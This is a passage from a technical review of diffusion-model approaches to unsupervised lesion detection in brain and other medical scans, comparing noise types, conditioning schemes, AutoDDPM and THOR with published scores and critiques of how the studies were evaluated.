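because the cross term averages to zero. The noise adds the same γ² everywhere, so it drowns every wave whose own power is below γ², and the short waves are the weakest. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that short waves lose their signal faster as well as sooner.

If an image's power falls with the square of the frequency, a common approximation for photographs, the shortest wavelength that survives the noise grows in proportion to σ_t, or about sevenfold between t = 50 and t = 300. If the noise hides waves shorter than 4 pixels at t = 50, it hides those shorter than about 29 pixels at t = 300. A round lesion with an area of 570 pixels is about 27 pixels across and consists largely of waves about twice that long, so most of it survives at t = 300.

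This order is useful for generating images, and *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) uses it to save computation by starting at low resolution and adding pixels only as finer detail emerges. Detecting large lesions requires nearly the opposite order.

### Simplex noise

If white noise spares broad shapes, noise that contains broad shapes might hide a tumour without destroying the folds. In *AnoDDPM*, Wyatt, Leach and colleagues (2022) tried this with simplex noise, which computer graphics artists use to generate landscapes. To make the noise, a program covers the image with a grid of equilateral triangles and assigns a random direction to each corner. At each point in the image, it multiplies the direction at each nearby corner by the point's offset from that corner, then blends the results. Neighbouring points get similar values, so the pattern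 is smooth and blotchy.

A single grid produces blotches of one size. AnoDDPM therefore adds together six layers, called octaves, starting at a frequency of 2⁻⁶, or one cycle in 64 pixels. Each further octave has finer blotches and 0.8 times the strength of the one before. Summing the octaves also brings the noise values closer to a normal distribution, which the diffusion equations assume. Training is the same except that the network learns to predict simplex noise.

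The coarse layers of noise hide more of a large lesion. The network also learns to remove blotches, so it may remove a tumour that resembles one.

Wyatt and colleagues trained a diffusion model on T1 scans of 100 healthy people, with the skull left in, and tested it on four slices from each of 22 tumour patients. They added noise to the scans up to t = 250 and flagged every pixel whose squared error exceeded 0.5. Simplex noise gave an average Dice score of 0.383 and an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.009 and 0.601 for white Gaussian noise.

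The Dice scores exaggerate the difference between Gaussian and simplex noise. A pixel is flagged only if its squared error exceeds 0.5, which means a brightness difference above 0.71. A model with generally smaller errors would flag almost nothing at that threshold, even if its errors were larger on tumour pixels than on healthy ones. The Gaussian model flagged only 3% of the tumour pixels. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it still shows a clear advantage for simplex noise. But Wyatt and colleagues picked t = 250 because it worked best on this same dataset, and 22 patients is a small sample.

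With simplex noise, the noise level t still had to be chosen. Its best value differed greatly between two patients with large tumours, which suggests that tumour size alone does not determine it. The detector also performed poorly on tumours close to the brain's folds and sometimes added ventricles to slices that should have none, a severe form of content drift.

A more recent comparison supports the advantage on large lesions. Roy, Dorent and Burgos (2026), in *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior*, trained both versions of AnoDDPM with the same network on healthy FLAIR slices and tested them on BraTS. Simplex noise raised the best-case Dice from 0.367 to 0.631 on slices with large tumours, and by less, from 0.318 to 0.515, on slices with medium tumours. The study also used PET scans, which map the brain's glucose uptake, with simulated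 Alzheimer's disease that lowers uptake in some regions. There the score rose from 0.252 to 0.409, so the benefit is not confined to bright tumours. The study had no group of small lesions. According to the *autoDDPM* project page, by Bercea and colleagues, simplex noise works better for larger anomalies but misses subtle ones.

Results on ultrasound are much less favourable. *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Mykula, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) compared Gaussian and simplex noise on mid-pregnancy scans. The detector classified whole images as normal or abnormal, without outlining the abnormalities. The table gives the SSIM on healthy images, on the 100-point scale, and the AUROC for telling abnormal images from healthy ones.

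| Noise level t | Gaussian: SSIM | Gaussian: AUROC | Simplex: SSIM | Simplex: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.8 | 0.435 | 80.8 | 0.708 |
| 100 | 89.5 | 0.486 | 74.9 | 0.500 |
| 150 | 88.7 | 0.518 | 74.1 | 0.333 |
| 200 | 87.9 | 0.518 | 73.1 | 0.462 |
| 250 | 87.6 | 0.638 | 74.1 | 0.458 |
| 300 | 86.7 | 0.574 | 74.1 | 0.490 |

With Gaussian noise, higher noise levels worsened reconstructions but improved detection, much as in the stroke experiment. Simplex noise gave the best AUROC at t = 50, but did no better than guessing at every other level. It also left visible artefacts on both healthy and abnormal images. Mykula and colleagues suspect that simplex noise interacts badly with speckle, the grainy texture inherent to ultrasound images.

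The test set had only 18 abnormal and 12 healthy images, from 13 patients. An AUROC of 0.7 on so few images has a standard error of about 0.10, even before accounting for some images coming from the same patient, so the gap between the best simplex result (0.708) and the best Gaussian one (0.638) could easily be due to chance. The best simplex setting had an AUPRC of 0.789 and the best Gaussian one 0.735, but random guessing would score 0.60 because 18 of the 30 images are abnormal. The two models also used different brightness scales, from 0 to 1 for Gaussian noise and from −1 to 1 for simplex, so t = 50 meant a different amount of noise relative to the image for each model. The artefacts are better evidence against simplex noise in ultrasound than the detection scores are.

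### Coarse noise and the size of lesions

Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) tuned both the coarseness and the strength of the noise in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*. Their coarse noise is simpler than simplex noise. They draw a 16×16 grid of random values and stretch it smoothly over the image, which produces blotches about eight pixels wide in a 128×128 slice.

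Researchers have used coarse noise in diffusion models and also in a denoising autoencoder, the type of detector that beat a brightness threshold on FLAIR in the comparison by Cai and colleagues. In training, this network learns to remove coarse noise added once to each healthy scan, but at test time it receives the patient's scan without added noise. If the lesion looks enough like a blotch of that noise, the network removes it. The input still contains every fold of the healthy tissue, so the detector avoids the usual cause of content drift.

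Adding noise to individual pixels worked poorly for both diffusion models and denoising autoencoders, on brain tumours in MRI and on several diseases in head CT. Coarser noise improved both, and similar settings suited them. The diffusion models still erased some of the brain's folds along with the lesions, and the denoising autoencoder was faster and more accurate.

Training with noise blotches of one size does not seem to limit the network to removing lesions of that size. Kascenas and colleagues inserted artificial spheres of different sizes into scans and found no link between the coarseness of the training noise and the size of the spheres that the model detected well.

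Results on real small lesions suggest the opposite. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection using Aggregated Normative Diffusion*, Frotscher, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) trained several detectors on the tumour-free slices of BraTS, with four contrasts per patient. They tested the detectors on tumours and on two multiple sclerosis datasets, MSSEG (52 patients) and Ljubljana (24 patients). The table gives the AUPRC after a 3×3×3 median filter. ANDi is the paper's new detector.

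| Detector | Tumours (BraTS) | Multiple sclerosis (MSSEG) | Multiple sclerosis (Ljubljana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder, coarse noise | 0.835 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 0.731 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| ANDi, pyramidal noise | 0.829 | 0.321 | 0.422 |
| FLAIR brightness | 0.795 | 0.465 | 0.403 |

The denoising autoencoder was the best of the four on tumours but nearly useless on multiple sclerosis, even though many of the multiple sclerosis lesions could be found by brightness alone. Frotscher, Kapoor and colleagues think that coarse noise suits tumours because the noise resembles them. These results don't strictly contradict the sphere experiment, because multiple sclerosis lesions differ from tumours in shape, contrast and position as well as size, and these scans came from other hospitals. But a detector meant for unknown diseases has to handle these differences,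 so the results on patients matter more than those on spheres.

ANDi trains on pyramidal noise, which contains blotches of many sizes. This noise is a sum of random grids, all stretched to the size of the image. Each grid has between a quarter and a half as many pixels per side as the one before and 0.8 times its strength. The network learns to remove this mixture, but at test time ANDi adds only Gaussian noise. The network still treats coarse blotches as noise to remove, and the only coarse irregularity that does not belong to a healthy brain should be the lesion. On 62 validation patients with tumours, replacing Gaussian training noise with pyramidal noise raised the AUPRC from 0.268 to 0.674, by far the largest improvement from any change to the model itself.

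ANDi also combines many noise levels. For every t from 75 to 200, it adds fresh noise to the scan, predicts one denoising step and measures the squared distance from the step that would lead back to the actual scan. Apart from a constant for each level, this is the squared residual of a one-step reconstruction. ANDi then takes the geometric mean over all levels, which favours pixels with large errors at every level. For example, squared errors of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.0001 have an ordinary mean of 0.06 but a geometric mean of 0.009. A pixel with large errors at only some levels, as may happen in healthy tissue, therefore scores much lower than it would with an ordinary mean.

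*OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), a detector for brain injury in newborns who lacked oxygen, adds up scores over several intermediate noise levels for a similar reason. It adds noise to the original scan separately for each level, so an error at one level cannot spread to the next. Combining levels makes the result less sensitive to any one value of t, but someone still has to choose the range.

The size of the filter applied afterwards also favours some lesion sizes over others. When Frotscher, Kapoor and colleagues enlarged ANDi's median filter from three voxels a side to five, the AUPRC rose from 0.829 to 0.858 on tumours but fell from 0.321 to 0.174 on the multiple sclerosis dataset MSSEG.

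How much one noise pattern outperforms another also depends on how carefully researchers tune each one. In *Synomaly Noise and Multi-Stage Diffusion*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tuned the noise level, smoothing and threshold separately for each pattern, on brain tumours in MRI, liver tumours in CT and neck artery deposits in ultrasound. The table gives the Dice scores, with the best noise level in brackets.

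| Training noise | Brain MRI | Liver CT | Artery ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.613 (300) | 0.267 (300) | 0.347 (800) |
| Simplex | 0.613 (200) | 0.537 (200) | 0.413 (700) |
| Coarse | 0.592 (700) | 0.402 (800) | 0.230 (800) |
| Pyramidal | 0.620 (350) | 0.283 (250) | 0.344 (800) |

On brain MRI, the four noise patterns performed almost equally well, whereas Wyatt and colleagues and Roy and colleagues found wide gaps. Smoothing may explain part of this difference. The Gaussian model did best when a wide, 15-pixel filter blurred both scan and reconstruction before subtraction, while the simplex model did best with no blurring. Blurring averages away the fine-detail errors that white noise causes but leaves large tumours visible. On liver CT, simplex noise was clearly better even after tuning. Simplex noise therefore has an advantage in some settings, but a comparison that applies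 the same post-processing to every model can overstate it.

### Training on synthetic lesions

Coarse noise works partly because it looks like disease, and some researchers have gone further by training the network to remove artificial lesions. Bi and colleagues make these lesions by blurring an image of random noise and keeping only the areas above a threshold, which leaves irregular blobs. They then brighten or darken the noise inside the blobs and add the result to a healthy scan. At test time they add only Gaussian noise. Because the network has been trained to remove blobs, it needs less noise per pass. With several short passes, the Dice score rose to 0.739 on brain MRI (150 steps per pass) and 0.731 on artery ultrasound (250 steps per pass).

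Bi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more noise steps raise recall but lower precision. Their method improved both measures over Gaussian noise on all three datasets. But they made the blobs brighter than their surroundings for brain tumours and artery deposits, and darker for liver tumours. They also adjusted the blobs' size and contrast to the disease, and confined them to the liver or the artery where that made sense. Although the detector trained only on healthy images, its noise was therefore designed to roughly resemble the lesions it had to find. A dark lesion in a brain scan would be a fairer test of how well it detects unexpected lesions.

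DISYRE, by Naval Marimont, Baugh and colleagues (2024), in *DISYRE*, drops random noise altogether and makes its lesions from healthy tissue. The program takes a healthy image x_0 and a patch x_fp from another healthy person's scan, and blends the two inside a randomly shaped mask m:

x_t = (1 − α_t·m)·x_0 + α_t·m·x_fp

The mask m is 1 in the middle of the synthetic lesion, falls off softly towards its edge and is 0 elsewhere. The blending weight α_t rises from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, following the schedule of an ordinary diffusion model. If a pixel in the middle of the mask has brightness 0.45 and the foreign patch has 0.85 there, the blend is 0.55 at α = 0.25 and 0.75 at α = 0.75. Near the edge, where m might be 0.2, the same brightnesses give only 0.51 at α = 0.75. The soft edge stops the network from finding the patch by its outline. The network receives the blended image x_t and the step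 t, and learns to return the original image x_0.

At test time, the program treats the patient's scan as if it were fully corrupted, at t = 100. The network predicts a healthy version, x̂_0, and the program adds the absolute difference between x̂_0 and the input to the anomaly map. It then mixes x̂_0 with the input, using the α of a lower step, and repeats the process with the result. With steps of 25, this takes four passes.

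No noise ever covers the scan, so the network sees all of the patient's healthy anatomy, and the main cause of the noise paradox is gone. A different form of the choice remains. In DISYRE, t does not determine how much of the scan disappears but tells the network how strong a corruption to expect. Naval Marimont and colleagues trained on 602 healthy people and measured AUPRC for single passes at different values of t, and for the accumulated map:

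| Setting | Stroke (ATLAS, T1) | Tumours (BraTS, T1) | Tumours (BraTS, T2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, t = 25 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| One pass, t = 50 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| One pass, t = 75 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| One pass, t = 100 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Accumulated, steps of 25 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.76 |

The best single pass was at t = 75 for strokes, t = 50 for tumours on T1 and t = 100 for tumours on T2. Accumulation matched or beat the best single pass for strokes and T2 tumours. On T1 tumours it scored ten points lower than the pass at t = 50, but choosing that value would have required labelled tumours. Step size made little difference.

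DISYRE still relies on an assumption about what lesions look like, but a broader one than that they are bright or dark blobs. Its synthetic patches can be brighter or darker than the tissue they replace, and they often have the wrong texture for their position, a kind of anomaly that plain residuals detected poorly in the simulations of Meissen and colleagues. This assumption alone does not explain DISYRE's results, because another network, trained on the same synthetic lesions to mark them directly instead of restoring the healthy image, scored well below it, with 0.18 on strokes and 0.51 on T2 tumours. DISYRE also ranked first overall in the later benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues, which covers several kinds of lesion.

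A detector that relies on synthetic anomalies can fail badly when the anomalies in the test images look different. In the study by Roy and colleagues, IterMask2, another detector of this kind, had the highest best-case Dice of all the methods on large tumours in FLAIR, 0.787. On PET scans with simulated Alzheimer's disease, where large regions become slightly dimmer and there is no distinct lesion, its AUPRC was 0.17, compared with 0.645 for a variational autoencoder. Roy and colleagues did not test DISYRE, so it is unclear whether training on foreign patches prepares a network for such diffuse changes.

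## Conditioned diffusion models and false positives from brightness changes

The noise that hides a lesion also hides how bright the patient's healthy tissue is. A diffusion model can therefore reconstruct every fold of the brain in the right place but make the image slightly too bright or too dark. Behrendt and colleagues regard this form of content drift as a major cause of false positives. Their detector, cDDPM, gives the denoiser separate information about brightness.

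### A small shift across the whole brain

Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.50 and a faint lesion 0.55. The model removes the lesion and reproduces the anatomy perfectly, but makes the whole image uniformly brighter or darker.

| Reconstruction | Reconstructed tissue | Residual, healthy tissue | Residual, lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct brightness | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 too bright | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
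| 0.08 too dark | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

When the reconstruction has the correct brightness, a threshold of 0.04 flags only the lesion. If the reconstruction is 0.08 too bright, the same threshold flags all the healthy tissue and misses the lesion. If it is 0.08 too dark, the threshold flags the entire brain.

The visibility condition from the simulated lesions gives the general rule. With the same error b at every pixel, a lesion that changes the brightness by d scores higher than healthy tissue only if

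|d − b| > |b|

For a bright lesion, this means that b must be less than d/2. A lesion with d = 0.05 has a smaller residual than the healthy tissue when the reconstruction is more than 0.025 too bright. Post-processing does not help. If every residual in a block is 0.08, the median filter returns 0.08, and the false alarm is far too large for the program to delete as a small cluster.

At noise level 500, the noise is about 3.4 times as strong as the scan. Even if the noise were independent at every pixel, averaging it over about 5,000 brain pixels would leave an uncertainty of about 0.05 in the overall brightness, as much as the faint lesion in the example. Behrendt and colleagues used simplex noise, which forms broad blotches and so averages out less well. The denoiser probably shifts its estimate of overall brightness towards that of a typical training scan.

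A new scanner makes that guess less accurate. Rescaling can match the overall range of brightness, but the relative brightness of fluid, grey matter and white matter depends on the scanner's settings, so one tissue may still be too bright and another too dark. Frotscher and colleagues found scanner-related effects in most of the detectors they tested.

### How cDDPM corrects the brightness

In cDDPM, a second network, the encoder, takes the noise-free scan and compresses each slice into a vector c of 128 numbers. Like an autoencoder's short code, the vector can hold rough shapes and brightness but little fine detail. Another small network turns the noise level t into 128 more numbers.

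At each level of the denoiser, a further small network converts these 256 numbers into a scale γ and a shift β for each channel. A channel is one of the many feature maps that the denoiser computes from the image. If f is a value in that map, the new value is

f′ = f·(1 + γ) + β

With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a value of 0.50 becomes 0.60. The same γ and β apply everywhere in a channel, so the encoder cannot set individual pixels in the reconstruction. It can only strengthen or weaken patterns that the denoiser computes.

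Behrendt and colleagues first trained the encoder to fill in the missing 65% of healthy scans, then trained it together with the denoiser. To find out what the vector contains, they gave the denoiser pure noise, so that all information about the patient came from the encoder. The plain diffusion model produced a generic brain, while cDDPM produced a blurred version of the patient's own, with roughly the right brightness. When they removed half of the image given to the encoder, the reconstruction matched the local brightness only in the half that remained.

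The vector therefore describes brightness region by region. This helps with uneven brightness, but a large tumour is also a region of unusual brightness.

The models were trained on healthy IXI scans, separately for T1 and T2, in five rounds with 358 scans each. The table gives the best-case Dice. The three diffusion models average reconstructions from three noise levels.

| Detector | Tumours (BraTS, T2) | Multiple sclerosis (MSLUB, T2) | Stroke (ATLAS, T1) | White matter spots (WMH, T1) |
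|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness threshold | 0.303 | 0.077 | 0.047 | 0.103 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.488 | 0.076 | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Plain diffusion | 0.503 | 0.097 | 0.202 | 0.121 |
| Patched diffusion | 0.536 | 0.128 | 0.199 | 0.101 |
| cDDPM | 0.563 | 0.140 | 0.242 | 0.116 |

The improvement was statistically significant for tumours and strokes but not for multiple sclerosis, and white matter spots showed no improvement. Most of the gain came from the conditioning. With one noise level and no pre-training, conditioning raised the score from 0.494 to 0.545 on tumours and from 0.176 to 0.226 on strokes. Pre-training then added 0.012 on tumours and almost nothing on strokes, and averaging across noise levels added 0.006 on tumours and 0.016 on strokes.

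The median filter had a larger effect than any of these. Without it, cDDPM's AUPRC on tumours fell from 0.588 to 0.397.

The tumour result holds even when thresholds are chosen on patients outside the test set. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee chose them this way in their 2026 comparison, and cDDPM had a Dice score of 0.52 with an average false-positive volume of 12.9 cm³.

### Other scanners and altered contrasts

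To test cDDPM on unfamiliar scanners, Behrendt and colleagues measured the average reconstruction error on tissue outside the expert outlines:

| Model | IXI, T2 | BraTS, T2 | IXI, T1 | ATLAS, T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 0.0143 | 0.0180 | 0.0160 | 0.0234 |
| Patched diffusion | 0.0097 | 0.0121 | 0.0112 | 0.0190 |
| cDDPM | 0.0097 | 0.0123 | 0.0114 | 0.0168 |

Conditioning cut the error by roughly 30% on every dataset. But in both the plain and the conditioned model, the error still rose by about a quarter from IXI to BraTS and by nearly half from IXI to ATLAS. In relative terms, cDDPM is therefore no less sensitive to a new dataset. Scanner differences may not account for all of the increase, because some of it may come from tissue that the disease has altered outside the outlined lesions.

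They also simulated other contrasts by raising each pixel's brightness to a power between 0.3 and 2. A power of 2, for example, darkens 0.50 to 0.25 but 0.90 only to 0.81. They then compared the brightness histograms of the scans and their reconstructions. The plain model's histograms clearly differed from the scans', while cDDPM's were much closer. On IXI, a measure of the distance between scan and reconstruction histograms was 2.3, 4.0 and 17 times smaller for cDDPM than for the plain model at three contrast settings.

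The plotted histograms are better evidence than those factors. The paper calls the measure a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions value by value, but its formula subtracts one distribution's entropy, a measure of spread, from the other's. A uniform brightness change shifts the histogram without changing its spread, so the formula would give zero even if the whole reconstruction were too bright. The training scans also included random contrast changes of the same type, so the simulated contrasts were not entirely new to the models.

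### Does the encoder also pass on the lesion?

The encoder receives the patient's scan, including the lesion. Behrendt and colleagues rely on the short vector to keep the lesion out of the reconstruction. As evidence, they report the ratio of the average error on lesions to the average error on healthy tissue. Conditioning raised this ratio from 6.2 to 7.4 for tumours, from 3.4 to 4.5 for multiple sclerosis and from 5.0 to 5.7 for strokes. They conclude that conditioning does not help the model copy lesions.

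However, the ratio can rise simply because the healthy error falls. Multiplying the ratio by the healthy error gives the approximate residual on the lesions themselves:

| Dataset | Lesion residual, plain diffusion | Lesion residual, cDDPM | Change on lesions | Change on healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | 0.111 | 0.091 | −18% | −32% |
| MSLUB | 0.056 | 0.052 | −7% | −30% |
| ATLAS | 0.117 | 0.096 | −18% | −28% |
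| WMH | 0.075 | 0.053 | −30% | −29% |

The lesion residual fell on all four datasets, which could mean that the encoder passed on part of the lesion. The residual would also shrink, without any copying, if the plain model had made the tissue under a bright tumour too dark and cDDPM corrected that error. The averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. On the first three datasets, cDDPM reduced the healthy error by a larger proportion than the lesion residual, which makes lesions easier to pick out. On WMH, both fell by about the same proportion, and detection did not improve.

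In *Unsupervised Contrastive Analysis for Salient Pattern Detection using Conditional Diffusion Models*, Patrício, Barbano and colleagues (2024) train the encoder to ignore lesions. To imitate a tumour, they damage a healthy scan with a random cut-out or added noise. The encoder learns to give the damaged and undamaged versions nearly the same vector, and different vectors to other people's scans. The vector should then describe the patient but not the damage.

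They first tested this on photographs of faces, treating glasses as the anomaly. Compared with an unconditioned diffusion model, the squared error fell from 0.0004 to 0.0003 on faces without glasses and rose from 0.0095 to 0.0099 on faces with them. Both changes are in the right direction but very small. On brain tumours, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee found no difference in Dice between this method and cDDPM when both flagged the same volume of healthy tissue, so training the encoder to ignore artificial damage brought no measurable advantage there.

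Weakening the conditioning also has a drawback. In experiments on newborns' brain scans, *OpenMAP-HIE* reports that weaker conditioning made the detector more sensitive to differences but also introduced changes unrelated to the lesion.

### Leaving part of the scan visible

The patched diffusion model in the tables, pDDPM, comes from an earlier paper by much the same team, Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*. It has no encoder. Instead, it adds noise to one patch of the scan and leaves the rest intact:

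x̃_t = M·x_t + (1 − M)·x_0

Here M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A 96×96-pixel slice has four 48×48 patches. The model denoises them one at a time, and the program stitches the results together. The noise should hide a lesion inside the patch, while the surrounding tissue indicates the right anatomy and brightness.

pDDPM raised the Dice score on BraTS from 0.407 to 0.490, using a threshold chosen on 100 other tumour patients. Placing the patches at random gave 0.445, and placing them on a fixed grid gave 0.478. Counting only the error inside the patch during training produced the rest of the gain. The error on healthy scans fell from 0.0135 to 0.0111, so the extra context reduced content drift.

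The protection against copying fails when a lesion extends beyond the patch. A tumour in the middle of the slice crosses the borders of the grid, so part of it is always visible to the network, which may continue it into the noised patch. Patches of 60×60 pixels worked better on tumours than the standard size, which fits this explanation. The intact tissue also did little to protect against the effects of changing datasets. In the later tests, pDDPM's error on healthy tissue rose by 70% between IXI and ATLAS, compared with 46% for plain diffusion, and it detected strokes no better than plain diffusion did.

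In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Images Using Masked Diffusion Model* (2023), Iqbal, Khalid and colleagues blank out patches covering 10% to 90% of the brain, add noise and train their model, mDDPM, to restore the complete healthy image. In a second version they blank out random spatial frequencies instead, and in a third they paste patches altered this way into the original scan. At test time, the model receives a noised scan with no masking, and Iqbal and colleagues expect it to treat a tumour like a damaged patch.

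Their third version did best, with a Dice score of 0.530 on tumours, against 0.491 for pDDPM and 0.408 for plain diffusion. They chose the threshold on the test data. It is impossible to tell from Dice scores alone whether the model copied less of the tumour or made fewer errors elsewhere. Unlike pDDPM, this version has no intact tissue at test time from which to judge brightness.

### Showing the model the whole scan

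The simplest way to preserve a patient's healthy tissue is to give the denoiser the whole scan as a second input image. Behrendt and colleagues decided against this because the model could copy that input. The survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this kind of failure an "identity shortcut".

Baugh and colleagues try to train the model not to copy anomalies from its second input. They add a synthetic anomaly to a healthy scan and use the result as the second input, with the original scan as the target. The loss therefore penalises the model for reproducing the anomaly. Five procedures create the anomalies by blending in foreign tissue, deforming the anatomy or changing the brightness. In 20% of the training examples, the second input is left uncorrupted so that the model also learns to keep healthy scans unchanged. At test time, the model starts from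 pure noise and receives the patient's scan at every denoising step.

The best-case Dice was 0.34 on strokes, compared with 0.22 for the next best method, and 0.27 on tiny lesions in retinal photographs, compared with 0.19. The models were not trained on these diseases, so their training carried over to some real lesions. The scores of 0.34 and 0.27 each come from an ensemble of ten models, each trained on three of the five procedures. Single models averaged 0.28 on strokes.

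This training penalises the model only for copying synthetic anomalies, so Baugh and colleagues overstate its effect when they say it guarantees that the model removes anomalies. If a real lesion looks more like healthy tissue than like any synthetic anomaly, the model has all the information it needs to reproduce the lesion.

Their anomaly map also makes brightness shifts less harmful, because it uses structural similarity (SSIM) instead of the absolute residual. If the scan has a brightness of 0.50 and the reconstruction 0.58, the brightness part of SSIM is about

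2·0.50·0.58 / (0.50² + 0.58²) ≈ 0.99

where 1 is a perfect match. The other reconstruction methods in the comparison used SSIM too, so this does not explain the lead over them.

A new scanner may still cause problems. The ensemble's AUROC for detecting slices with strokes was 0.75, slightly below the best method's 0.78. Baugh and colleagues suspect that differences in scanners and patients made all the ATLAS scans look abnormal. Training a model to undo artificial brightness changes could contribute to this if the model learns to "correct" the ordinary appearance of scans from an unfamiliar scanner.

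*Conditional diffusion models for guided anomaly detection in brain images* (Lawry Aguila, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of conditioning in a three-dimensional model that works on compressed scans. Both versions learned to remove synthetic lesions. One received the damaged scan as extra input channels, much as in Baugh and colleagues' model, and the other received a vector of 1,280 numbers that scaled and shifted the features, as in cDDPM. On synthetic lesions in all five datasets, the vector version had a higher Dice score and a 62% to 68% lower false-positive rate. Giving a model more information about the patient therefore does not always reduce false alarms, although the extra channels held a compressed scan rather than the full-resolution image Baugh and colleagues used.

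On real strokes, the version with the vector had a Dice score about 15% higher than that of the next best method. But Lawry Aguila and colleagues made their synthetic lesions by distorting expert outlines of strokes from other patients in ATLAS, the dataset they used for this test. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can remove strokes without copying them, but weak evidence that it would do the same for a disease whose lesions have other shapes.

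## AutoDDPM and THOR: replacing only the tissue that looks abnormal

A conditioned diffusion model still redraws the whole brain, so any part of the healthy anatomy can change. Bercea and colleagues proposed AutoDDPM after their noise-level experiment on stroke scans. It first marks the tissue that looks abnormal, then replaces only that tissue in the patient's scan. Two later detectors, THOR and MAD-AD, choose what to replace in other ways.

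### How AutoDDPM works

AutoDDPM uses one diffusion model, trained on healthy scans, in two passes. In the first pass, it adds noise to the scan x up to t = 200 and denoises it to get a reconstruction x̂_0. Bercea and colleagues chose this noise level because it was enough to remove the lesions. This much noise also damages the brain's folds in the reconstruction, but they accepted this because most of the healthy tissue will come from the original scan.

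The program then computes an anomaly map from two measures of difference:

m = norm95(|x̂_0 − x|) · LPIPS(x̂_0, x)

The first factor is the residual, rescaled within each scan. The second, LPIPS, compares features that a pretrained image-recognition network extracts from the two images, so it responds to texture and shape as well as brightness. The program slightly widens the bright areas of the map and applies a threshold to produce a mask M, which is 1 where the tissue looks suspicious and 0 elsewhere. Bercea and colleagues deliberately made the mask generous, since later steps can correct for healthy tissue wrongly included in it but not for a lesion left out.

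The second pass starts at only t = 50, from a noised copy of the first reconstruction. At every step, the program prepares two versions of the next, slightly cleaner image. One is the original scan with fresh noise, and the other is the model's denoised version of the current image. It stitches them together along the mask:

x_(t−1) = (1 − M)·x_(t−1)^scan + M·x_(t−1)^model

The noise added to the scan has a weight of 0.17 at step 50 and about 0.01 at the last step, so the final image is practically identical to the original scan outside the mask.

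The two parts may not match in brightness or line up at the border, because the model denoised the inside before the latest version of the outside was in place. The program therefore adds one step of noise to the joined image,

x_t = sqrt(1 − β_t)·x_(t−1) + sqrt(β_t)·ε

and denoises and stitches it again. It does this five times at each step, and each round gives the model another chance to fit the new tissue to its surroundings. This re-sampling comes from RePaint, an image-editing method that needs a ready-made mask.

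Finally, the program multiplies the new anomaly map by the first one. A real lesion should stand out in both maps, but a false alarm may appear in only one.

### Scores and ablations

The table compares AutoDDPM with the plain model's best result at any of the six noise levels, with all scores in percent.

| Measure | AutoDDPM | Plain diffusion, best level |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, healthy slices | 93.41 | 80.10 (t = 50) |
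| AUPRC | 14.48 | 4.25 (t = 300) |
| Best-case Dice, all strokes | 22.75 | 8.39 (t = 300) |
| Best-case Dice, small | 7.46 | 3.90 (t = 150) |
| Best-case Dice, medium | 23.65 | 9.65 (t = 300) |
| Best-case Dice, large | 36.77 | 24.83 (t = 300) |

With a single setting, AutoDDPM beat the plain model's best level on every measure. The SSIM is good evidence of reduced content drift, but it is no evidence that lesions disappear, because a program that returned every scan unchanged would score 100. The Dice scores are better evidence that lesions disappear, though 7.46% on small lesions is still very low.

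Bercea and colleagues also tested AutoDDPM without the final multiplication by the first map. The overall Dice score fell to 19.94%, still more than twice that of plain diffusion. The score fell by a third on small lesions, to 4.95%, but rose slightly on large ones, to 37.03%. Their only evidence for re-sampling is a set of example images, in which simple stitching leaves visible seams and mismatched brightness. They did not test AutoDDPM without LPIPS, so it is unclear how much LPIPS contributes.

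### THOR returns healthy tissue during denoising

AutoDDPM fixes its mask before the second pass. THOR, short for Temporal Harmonization for Optimal Restoration, makes new masks while it denoises. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models with Implicit Guidance for Medical Anomaly Detection*, start it from t = 350 with Gaussian noise or t = 250 with simplex noise. At selected steps on the way down, the program compares the model's current estimate of the clean image with the scan, again using the residual and LPIPS. It rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, fills small gaps and widens the bright areas. It then uses this mask m to mix the two images:

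mixed image = m·x̂_0 + (1 − m)·x

This mask can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.80 and the model's healthy estimate is 0.45. If m is 0.9, the mixed pixel is about 0.49 and the lesion is nearly gone. If m is only 0.3, the mixed pixel is about 0.70, so denoising continues from an image that contains most of the lesion.

The final anomaly score is the harmonic mean of the n intermediate maps, taken before the widening:

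S = n / (1/m_1 + 1/m_2 + … + 1/m_n)

A single low value pulls this mean down sharply. A pixel with values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.6, but one with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.02 scores less than 0.06. This suppresses healthy pixels that the model reconstructs poorly at only some steps, but it equally suppresses a lesion that the model reproduces at just one step.

On the ATLAS slices, the best-case Dice scores in percent were:

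| Detector | Noise | All strokes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | Gaussian | 8.05 | 1.37 | 9.53 | 25.65 |
| AutoDDPM | Gaussian | 16.95 | 4.55 | 22.07 | 43.47 |
| THOR | Gaussian | 20.41 | 9.14 | 26.34 | 41.26 |
| AnoDDPM | Simplex | 18.07 | 4.82 | 23.45 | 46.65 |
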